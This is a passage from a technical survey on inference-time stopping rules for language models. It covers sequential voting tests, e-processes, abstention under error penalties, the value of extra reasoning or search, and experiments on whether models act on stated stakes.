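The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain in the first row comes from three problems. Lee, Qi and colleagues think the gain arose because ConSol could go beyond 40 attempts when the answers disagreed. On one problem, a variant of the method made 63 attempts before it settled on the right answer, which by then had nine votes, while three other answers had six each.

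*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) gives a rule that, unlike Wald's limits, includes a penalty for each attempt. It applies to answers that a separate reward model can score. The rule stops when the best score so far is high enough that another attempt would raise it, on average, by no more than the penalty. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.02, it stops at a score of 0.8. If the answer matters four times as much, the relative penalty falls to 0.005, the stopping score rises to 0.9, and the expected number of attempts doubles from 5 to 10. In the paper's experiments, a version that learned the stopping score as it went matched the quality of a fixed number of attempts while making 15% to 35% fewer.

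### Betting against a hypothesis

Wald's test requires an exact alternative, such as 70%. The e-process, a newer tool, doesn't, and it is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets at even odds that the model's next answer will be 12. She stakes 40% of her money each time, so a win multiplies it by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. If the model gives this answer at most half the time, she can't expect to make money. If she turns her £1 into £20 anyway, that is strong evidence that the model gives the answer more than half the time.

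By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that her money ever reaches 1/*α* pounds in a game that is fair or worse is at most *α*. She has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20 and a 0.5% chance of ever reaching £200. If more than one in 20 such gamblers reached £20 and stopped there, they alone would hold more than £1 for every gambler who started. The group would then have made a profit on average, which can't happen in a game that is fair or worse.

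An e-process is a running measure of evidence with this property. The bound covers the whole sequence, so a developer can check after every answer and stop whenever she likes. She can also change the size of her bets, as long as each bet depends only on earlier answers. With 40% bets, the e-process equals the ratio in the simplified example, so she again needs 9 unanimous votes to reach 20 and 16 to reach 200.

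Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, used e-processes to test whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common one, even if its share is below half. Their method also puts an upper limit on how common any answer that hasn't yet appeared could be. The number of attempts needed grows slowly as the allowed error rate falls, but it roughly quadruples when an already small lead over the runner-up is halved. On emergency-room cases, where a model might rate how urgently a patient needs a doctor, one model's answers were so consistent that the method certified at least 98% of them, after about 12 attempts on average. Ota and colleagues stress that this certifies what the model answers most often, not that the answer is correct.

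### Committing or giving up within one trace

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, applied the betting idea to a single trace. Their software forces an answer at the end of each paragraph and counts how many answers in a row have matched, up to eight. It runs two sets of bets on a smoothed version of this count. One wins when the count is above its slow-moving average, and the other wins when the count falls. If the first set's winnings reach 1/*α*, the software stops the trace and returns the current answer. If the second set's winnings get there first, it stops working on the question and switches to a fallback. The developer doesn't need example questions to set the thresholds.

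On three models and four sets of mathematics problems, full traces averaged 72.6% accuracy. The method reached 57.4% with at most half the tokens, including those used for the forced answers. A rival method that set its thresholds from 50 example traces reached 54.5%, about 3 points lower, when it could only commit, and 44.1% when it could also give up. When the new method bet on the model's token probabilities instead of on matching answers, its accuracy fell to 36.4% at the same token budget.

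An *α* of 0.1 does not limit the chance of committing to a wrong answer to 10%. The bets are evidence against the null hypothesis that the count of matching answers has no tendency to exceed its own trend. That count can also rise when the model is settling on a wrong answer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* that answers within a trace often stop changing whether or not they are right.

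With *α* = 0.1, the software committed early to a wrong answer in 36% of the traces that would have ended in a right one. Cutting *α* to 0.01 only about halved this, to 19%. For signals that do drift upwards, Lee, Han and Kim also give a looser bound, which is *α* multiplied by a factor they measured from the traces. The factor ranged from 158 to 1,118, so even at *α* = 0.01 the bound is above 100% and provides no guarantee. They recommend adding a calibration step wherever an application needs a strict limit on wrong answers, so the method loses its main convenience, working without calibration, when stakes are high.

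### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the best reason to stop is that a question can't be answered. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of this in the wording of the trace. They compared traces for answerable school mathematics problems with traces for versions that lacked a necessary fact, and compiled 102 phrases that distinguish the two, such as "impossible to determine". Their software counts these phrases every 250 tokens and stops the trace if there are too many.

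They tested two rules for what counts as too many. The renewal rule uses the average gap between phrases, *μ*, and the standard deviation of the gaps, *σ*, in traces for answerable questions. After *t* tokens it calculates

*Z* = (number of phrases − *t*/*μ*) / √(*tσ*²/*μ*³),

which measures how far the count is above its expected value. For example, if *μ* and *σ* are both 400 tokens, a trace of 4,000 tokens should contain about 10 phrases, give or take 3. With an overall error rate of 5% and 20 checks, the rule stops the trace at 19 phrases or more. It relies on approximations, since the gaps aren't really independent and neither are the checks.

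The maxwise rule makes fewer assumptions. For each answerable question in a calibration set, the software records the highest density of phrases at any checkpoint. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maxima, say 5%, exceed it. Taking the maximum over the whole trace accounts for repeated checks. If new answerable questions resemble those in the calibration set, the rule will stop at most 5% of them.

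Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on school mathematics problems and tested them with 12 models on four sets of mathematics questions, three of which differed from the calibration problems. The renewal rule wrongly stopped 0.8% to 3.8% of answerable questions and correctly stopped 47% to 71% of unanswerable ones. The maxwise rule wrongly stopped 2.6% to 5.5% and correctly stopped 49% to 75%. Without a stopping rule, the models abstained on at most 9% of the unanswerable questions. When the maxwise rule used DEER's confidence score instead of phrases, it wrongly stopped 20% of the answerable questions in one set. The phrase rules did worst on the set with the shortest traces, because many of those traces ended before the first check.

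High stakes can call for a lower threshold here. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a medicine but leaves out the child's weight. If the software stopped the trace wrongly, the parent would spend a moment confirming the details, while a trace that runs on might end in a made-up dose. The developer should then accept more false alarms and let the software stop to ask on less evidence.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

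Tests on votes measure what a model usually answers. They indicate the correct answer only if the usual answer is usually right. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) states this premise and checks it by experiment. Suppose a misconception makes a model give the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time. In the simplified example, even the stricter test, with a limit of 180, would accept that answer more than 99% of the time, after about 30 votes on average. A higher limit would only delay this.

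Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm by sampling two small models, neither trained for reasoning, 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised their average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. This happens when the most common answer is wrong, because a large vote will almost always choose it, while a single attempt will sometimes be right. Agreement was a poor guide to these cases, since even where it was highest, the most common answers were right only 52.5% and 28.6% of the time.

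Stronger models can have the same problem. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, lower than the 78.5% for a single call, because the runs often misread a scene in the same way. Giving more weight to confident votes is unlikely to help much. Althoubi tried this in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

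Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, work out which claims an e-process can still support when samples are correlated:

| Claim | Samples | Does the error rate hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives this answer to this question more than half the time | Separate attempts at the question | Yes |
| The same | Attempts that branch from one shared piece of reasoning | Only for continuations of that piece |
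| On questions of this kind, the model's favoured answer gets more than half its votes on average | Many attempts at one question | No |
| The same | One result from each of many independent questions | Yes |
| The answer is right | Any of these | No |

They illustrate the third and fourth rows with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems. A first batch of attempts picked a candidate answer for each problem, and the candidates then received only about 42.5% of later votes on average. A test on one problem at a time still accepted the candidate on 24% of the problems. It may well have been right about those problems, but any one of these results would have been misleading as evidence about AIME problems in general. A test that counted each problem once did not accept the general claim. In this data, even unlimited attempts at the same problem would have given only about as much information on the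 general claim as one attempt at each of two different problems.

Shared errors can persist even when a developer polls different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote didn't always select it. The study concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. For the parent's question about a dose, giving the model the leaflet that comes with the medicine would probably help more than collecting another hundred votes.

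## Answer, abstain or keep thinking

A model that isn't confident enough to answer can abstain or keep thinking. Most tests of longer thinking leave out abstention. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) ran an early test that included it. They varied the token budget and the confidence threshold together, then scored the results under different penalties for error.

### Budget and threshold together

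The test used two models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Thinking budgets ranged from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to end its thinking early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the software made it answer.

The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This is stricter than averaging them, as DEER does. The system gave the answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 0, 1 or 20 points.

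With a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and their accuracy rose with the budget. At 0.95, they answered few problems on small budgets, but those answers were very accurate. Larger budgets led them to answer more problems, sometimes with lower accuracy.

That fall in accuracy doesn't mean the extra thinking did harm. Suppose a model with a small budget answers 5 of the 30 problems and gets them all right. With a large budget, it answers 15 and gets 12 right. Its accuracy on the problems it answers falls from 100% to 80%, because the additional problems are harder. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, its score rises from 5 to 9.

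If the penalty for an error is 20 points, the large budget lowers the score from 5 to −48. It added ten answers, of which seven were right, and answers with a 70% chance of being right are worth giving only if the penalty is less than about 2.3 points. If the model's confidence were well calibrated and its threshold matched the penalty, the extra answers would on average be worth giving whatever the penalty. A larger budget can therefore lower the score when the model's confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

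The two models scored about equally well when they had to answer everything and errors carried no penalty. But when each error was penalized 1 point and the threshold was 0.95, R1-32B did much better at larger budgets, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

Both models are now far behind the best, and each produced only one trace per problem, so the scores themselves matter little. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar but more thorough test on the 2025 AIME, with 64 runs per model and penalties of up to 1 point. They took the lowest token probability in an answer as the model's certainty and required at least 0.99. These are the scores out of 30 for two of their models:

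| Cost of an error | DeepSeek 14B: best score | Score at 31,000 tokens | Phi-4: best score | Score at 31,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.98 (at 31,000 tokens) | 13.98 | 21.39 (at 26,000) | 21.39 |
| 0.25 | 11.18 (at 15,000) | 10.28 | 20.50 (at 26,000) | 20.38 |
| 0.5 | 9.42 (at 12,000) | 6.59 | 19.62 (at 20,000) | 19.36 |
| 1 | 6.91 (at 11,000) | −0.78 | 18.03 (at 20,000) | 17.33 |

The best budget fell as the penalty rose. By these figures, DeepSeek 14B had answered about 29 of the 30 problems by 31,000 tokens, 14 correctly and 15 incorrectly. Its average certainty had kept rising after the number of correct answers levelled off, which would let more wrong answers pass the threshold. But part of the drop may come from the scoring, because Nogueira and colleagues kept some answers that were still below the threshold when the trace reached its limit. They also chose the best budgets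 after seeing the results.

Researchers disagree about whether longer thinking makes confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' confidence estimates became gradually more accurate as they reasoned, mainly because the models explored alternatives and backtracked. Both views could be right if confidence becomes more accurate while a model is still working out its answer, then rises too far once it has settled on one.

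### The value of a further step

Jurayj and colleagues did not penalize computation in their scores, so their results can't show when more thinking would justify the extra compute. Russell and Wefald developed a theory that addresses this directly in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat each step of reasoning as an action whose benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea back to 1968, when I. J. Good proposed using it to control a chess program's search.

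*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from taking a step and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for each step taken. A step can improve the decision only if it might change what the system does. A chess program gains nothing by exploring a line of play if it will make the same move whatever it finds.

Suppose a model is 85% confident in its answer, and one more step of reasoning will move its confidence to either 97% or 73%, with equal probability. Suppose also that its confidence is well calibrated, a right answer earns 1 point, and abstaining earns nothing.

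| Cost of an error | Best choice now | Best choice at 97% | Best choice at 73% | Gain from the step, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer (0.70) | Answer (0.94) | Answer (0.46) | 0 |
| 4 | Answer (0.25) | Answer (0.85) | Abstain (0) | 0.175 |
| 20 | Abstain (0) | Answer (0.37) | Abstain (0) | 0.185 |
| 100 | Abstain (0) | Abstain (0) | Abstain (0) | 0 |

Higher stakes don't always justify more thought. If the penalty for an error is 1 point, the model should answer whatever the step reveals. If the penalty is 100 points, it should abstain either way, because even 97% confidence is too low. The step is valuable only when the penalty is between about 2.7 and 32 points. It is most valuable at about 5.7 points, where the answering threshold is 85% and answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

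But the table covers only one more step of thinking. Suppose that a second step, taken after the first has raised confidence to 97%, would move it to 99.5% or 94.5% with equal chance. At 99.5%, answering is worth 0.495 points even when an error loses 100. The model has a one-in-four chance of reaching 99.5%, so planning both steps is worth about 0.12 points, and the first step is worth taking if each step deducts less than about 0.08. Hay and colleagues prove that a rule that looks one step ahead can stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop.

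They also prove that under the best policy, the average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. In the illustration, perfect information means learning the right answer, which earns 1 point. When an error loses 1 point, answering now has an expected score of 0.70, so perfect information is worth 0.30. If the penalty per step is 0.01, the best policy takes at most 30 steps on average.

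With a 20-point penalty for errors, the model would otherwise abstain, so perfect information is worth one point and the limit is 100 steps. Raising the penalty to 100 points leaves the limit unchanged, because the model can still avoid the loss by abstaining. If the reasoning model had to answer, as in the diffusion model, perfect information would be worth 3.15 points with the 20-point penalty and 15.15 with the 100-point penalty.

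The option to abstain therefore weakens the case for thinking longer when stakes are high, but the case is stronger again if abstaining is harmful. For example, if an error loses 100 points and abstaining loses 5, perfect information is worth 6 points. Someone asking about a possible overdose may face this situation, because a wrong answer could be disastrous but no answer is also bad.

### Abandoning a trace midway

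A model can abstain before it finishes reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when to abandon a trace partway through. The paper's value function gives the probability that the trace will end in a correct answer if the model continues. That probability can differ greatly from the model's confidence in its current answer, because the reasoning may be unfinished.

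Under their rule, the model abandons the trace when this probability falls below the reward for abstaining, on a scale where a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1. When the usual penalties are converted to this scale, the reward for abstaining equals the answering threshold, so higher stakes make the model give up sooner. If the penalty for an error is 20 times the reward for a right answer, the model abandons any trace with less than about a 95% chance of success.

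Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the value function is known exactly, their rule does at least as well as never abstaining, and better whenever the model can reach a point where the value is too low. It also does at least as well as checking the value only once, before the trace begins. But it can do worse than a single check at a later point, because some of the traces it abandons would have recovered by then.

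They also prove that no policy can beat the rule, but only if the underlying model is already the best possible. For questions with definite answers, such a model would always answer correctly if it could. With a fallible model, the rule can give up too soon. Suppose a trace has an 85% chance of success, an error loses 20 points, and one more step will move the chance to 97% or 73%, as in the illustration above. The rule abandons the trace immediately and misses a gain of 0.185 points, because its value function assumes the model will answer whatever happens and so leaves out the option of abandoning the trace later.

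In practice, the value function has to be estimated. The researchers trained a small probe to read the model's internal state at every token and predict whether the final answer would be right. They tested it on two small models from 2024, using school mathematics problems and much harder olympiad problems. For comparison, they tried methods that decide at a fixed point, either before the reasoning starts or after a set number of tokens. These are the results on the olympiad problems:

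| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best fixed-point method, abstaining on 90% | Abandoning midway, abstaining on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The probe was good at picking out the traces most likely to succeed. A probe trained on the school problems also worked well on the olympiad problems, which suggests it had learned something general. On average, the rule abandoned traces before they were half finished.

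But even these results aren't good enough for high stakes. When Qwen abstains on nine problems out of ten, it gets 91% of the rest right, so answering them is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than about 10 times the reward for a right answer. If the penalty is 20 times the reward, Qwen would do better to abstain on every problem. On the school problems, both models reached 99% accuracy when abstaining on 90%, which is enough for penalties of up to 99 times the reward.

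In this comparison, the researchers set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of abstention, which only requires the probe to rank traces correctly. A developer who wants to set the threshold based on how bad an error would be also needs the probe's estimates to be well calibrated, and Davidov and colleagues report that the probe's calibration could be better.

### Paying for outside evidence

A system can also look for new evidence. Suppose the 85% confident model in the illustration is answering a parent's question about a dose, and an error loses 100 points. One more step of reasoning is worth nothing on its own, but opening a leaflet that states the dose is worth one point, minus the points deducted for finding it.

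*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, could judge when gathering evidence was worth a smaller reward. In the simplest task, one of three boxes contained a prize. The model could open a box immediately or check one first, but each check multiplied the prize's value by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.7, for example, the model should immediately open a box that is 80% likely to hold the prize.

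When the prompt stated how likely each box was to hold the prize, the model followed the best policy in 94% of 100 games. It did so in 23% when the prompt omitted these probabilities, and in 20% when the prompt included them but the model had no reasoning trace. The model could therefore do the cost-benefit reasoning when given the probabilities.

In real tasks, someone has to estimate them. Ding and colleagues next gave the model factual questions and let it search a collection of documents before answering. As before, this discounted the reward. The model's stated confidence was initially off by an average of 62 percentage points, and an adjustment fitted on other questions cut this error to 3 points. Without searching, the model averaged 0.226 points per question. Always searching raised accuracy from 23% to 58% but, after the discount, lowered the average to 0.213. The model averaged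 0.283 when it could choose when to search, and 0.293 when it was also told its adjusted confidence.

In another task, the model had to write code to read a data file of unknown format. It could test its guesses about the format before running the code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested first, whatever the relative penalties for testing and running code. When the researchers also supplied estimated probabilities for the possible formats, it adapted its choice to the penalties, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

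These tasks varied the penalty for gathering evidence, but a wrong answer always scored zero. Penalizing errors can change whether a model should answer immediately or search first. Suppose a model is 50% sure of its answer, and a search would make it 95% sure but halve the 1-point reward for a right answer. With no penalty for errors, answering immediately is slightly better, averaging 0.50 points compared with 0.475. With a 4-point penalty, answering immediately loses 1.5 points on average, while searching first gains 0.275.

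Ning, Li and Kong (2026) compared thinking and searching more directly in *SearchHorizonBench*. They repeatedly ran a model from the same starting point, sometimes letting it search the web and sometimes making it answer from the information it already had. In one example, when asked where Leonard Nathan was born, the model was right in one of four attempts without searching and in all four with searching.

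Across 400 questions, searching raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829 per question. If a million tokens cost $1, each additional right answer costs about 14 cents on average, excluding any search fees. That may be too much to spend on a trivia question, but it is very little to spend on avoiding a mistake about a child's medicine.

The benefit of searching varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, and was very hard to predict. Adjustment substantially improved forecasts of whether the model would answer correctly, but the tested methods explained less than 2% of the variation in how much searching helped. Training some of them on up to 1,100 questions made little difference. Low confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a search will help. When an error would be serious and a search uses few resources,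 it may be better to search every time.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a much larger benefit from searching. They gave models statements from international climate reports and asked how confident the scientists had been in each one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without searching and 89.3% of the time with it. Longer thinking made a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, overestimate the scientists' confidence more. But the reports are public and state the confidence levels, so a search could find the answers. The task also measured how well models judge the scientists' confidence, not their own.

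Commercial models differ greatly in whether they search when they need to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked about well-known facts and about news that they believed was too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often abstained instead. Agents can also search for too long; *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that they rarely stop querying a tool even when they judge its results useless.

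Sometimes the person who made the request is the best source of evidence. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a rule for deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The rule estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty for an unsafe instruction is 20 points for carrying it out and 2 for asking about it. For a clear instruction, the penalty is 1 point for asking and 4 for refusing.

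Suppose the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe. With these penalties, the robot should carry it out if it is more than 94.7% likely to be clear, refuse if it is less than 40% likely, and otherwise ask. If the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction is 100 points instead, the upper threshold rises to 99.0% but the lower one stays at 40%. Higher stakes therefore make the robot ask more often but not refuse more often.

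Derner tested the rule on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the three alternatives, one of which was a prompt that stated the penalties. Models using the rule carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The rule required 11 model outputs per decision instead of one, partly because the model had to classify each instruction ten times.

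A simpler version used only the vote among those ten classifications, and in two of six model configurations it never carried out a clear instruction. All unanimous votes for "clear" get the same estimated probability, and if that is below the limit, no instruction can pass. For example, if those votes are right 93% of the time and the limit is 94.7%, the robot will never act. Derner solved this by adding graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk, which let the estimated probability rise above the limit for the clearest instructions.

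## Telling a model what a mistake costs

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually set the threshold themselves, as Jurayj and colleagues did when they varied budget and threshold together. It would be much simpler to tell the model how bad a mistake would be and let it adjust. People used such information in the Stroop experiments, slowing down and making fewer errors when a cue signaled a larger penalty. A language model could respond by abstaining more often, thinking longer, or both, but nearly all the research concerns abstention.

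### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state their scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. They point out that OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without putting numbers on the differences. The right numbers depend on the situation, since inventing an acronym's meaning does much less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. If the prompt states the rule, the same model can guess in a quiz and decline to guess a lift's weight limit.

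Under their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns *t*. The value *t* is also the answering threshold. Subtracting *t* from all three scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the familiar form, with a penalty for errors and 0 for abstaining. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of 3 points for an error, and a credit of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

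They tried the rule on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But a model that never answers scores zero in the penalty form, and at the two higher thresholds every model scored less than that. Moon quotes the scores:

| Model | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
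| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A negative score means the answers a model gave were right less often than the threshold required. By these figures, even Claude Opus 4.5, which did best at 0.9, was right on at most 80% of the questions it answered. The models moved in the right direction but not far enough. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the models were overconfident, as Kalai and colleagues conclude, or had reasonable confidence but applied the threshold badly.

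In a simple check, the model answered each question twice and compared the two answers. If they disagreed, it abstained, or picked the better answer when there was no penalty. On a test that counts only right answers, abstaining lowers the score because it discards some of them. With the rule stated in the prompt, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

### Penalties with almost no effect

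In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded much less to stated stakes. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers, and the model can answer or abstain. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for experts.

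The largest penalty was 100 points, which makes the answering threshold 99%. The models should have abstained on almost all of the hardest questions, but they answered nearly all of them. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with the formula. They took each stated confidence and let an answer through only if it reached *C*/(1 + *C*). These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of at least 10 points, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty:

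| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next with thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The formula raised all ten models' scores, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they hadn't used in their decisions. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often report their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. On these questions, though, the reports were also very inaccurate, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with the formula, no model scored higher than it would have by never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because its lower confidence led the formula to reject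 nearly all of its answers.

### Offering abstention or changing the threshold

If a model abstains more when the prompt states a penalty, it may be responding to the size of the penalty or just to the suggestion that it could abstain. Moon separated these two effects using 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, taken from three stages of training in each of four model families. The questions were short and factual, and the prompt stated the rule that Kalai and colleagues had used.

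With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

At 91%, abstention has little room to rise. But the higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points in four other models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line. Other changes of wording had a larger effect than changing the number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) had stated the rule as points lost for a mistake, and Moon found that this wording produced 24% abstention. Asking for a reply of a few words produced 9%, and allowing the model to say "I don't know", without any threshold, produced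 55%.

The models also didn't apply the threshold consistently on individual questions. A model that declines to answer a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 75%, unless its confidence has changed. One model made this kind of reversal on 40% of the questions.

The models might follow a threshold if they had a reliable probability to compare with it, so Moon supplied one. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it that the answer was, say, 80% likely to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At 80%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold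 from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

A good score at one threshold can also be misleading. OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero at a threshold of 0.75 because its usual abstention rate happened to suit that penalty. It abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9.

### Confidence that does drive abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports more favourable results. In the first of its four phases, models answered multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain. In the second, they could abstain, and GPT-4o did so on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or subject matter did. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

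A model can use its confidence to decide when to answer and still answer too often. By the formula, a threshold of 77% corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 points. But when GPT-4o chose to answer, it was right only 69% of the time, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. With that penalty, it would have scored below zero, as the newer models did in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention, using Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity the researchers could change. They averaged that activity over 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average for 25 on which it was much less confident. They then used a technique called activation steering, adding this difference to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28%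 of those questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and a quarter to changes in how it acted on a given level of confidence. This split is less certain than the overall effect because they chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's probability for its best answer with its probability for abstaining. The difference in activity may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer as well as confidence.

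In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The threshold and the model's own confidence had about equal influence on whether it abstained, but it was far too cautious. According to the fitted curve, at a threshold of 46%, it abstained half the time even when it was 80% confident.

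The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most often when the level was 100%. Their result shows that Gemma can respond to an instructed level, but not that it usually will.

These findings are compatible with the less favourable ones. A model might abstain whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold of its own, such as 77%, whatever the penalty in the prompt. Only the fourth phase tests the effect of changing the threshold, and its prompt gave the models more help than RiskEval's did. It included the threshold itself, an instruction to estimate confidence before deciding, and a description of abstaining as asking a better-informed model for advice. Multiple-choice questions also make abstaining as easy as picking another option.

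Model size probably matters too, since the models in Moon's main experiment were much smaller than GPT-4o. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, in which leading models declined more questions as the penalty grew, though not as many as the scoring justified. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

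### Stakes that distort a belief

Stakes can cause a bad decision in two ways. Suppose a student is 12% likely to drop out. Offering support she turns out not to need costs £100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs £1,000. The college should offer support whenever the probability is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The costs might lead an adviser to lower her estimate to 7% and decide against support, which would be correct at 7%. She needs help keeping her estimate steady. Another adviser might keep the estimate at 12% and decide against support anyway, in which case she needs help with the calculation. Either way, the expected loss is £120 instead of £88.

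*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors separately in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The models read short descriptions made from records in 20 datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. They estimated the probability of an event from the description alone, then estimated it again in a new conversation that also stated the costs and required a decision.

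Both errors were common. When the models gave short answers, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Adding costs to the prompt shifted the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between replies. In RiskEval, stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. But RiskEval compared different penalties and measured confidence in an answer, whereas Yamin and colleagues compared prompts with and without costs and asked for the probability of an event.

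When prompted to estimate the probability, list the payoffs and compare the expected values, the three more capable models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions. Writing out the calculation reduced these contradictions much more than it reduced the effect of the stakes on the models' probability estimates, which still shifted. Reasoning can therefore help a model apply the stakes to its decision even while they distort its belief.

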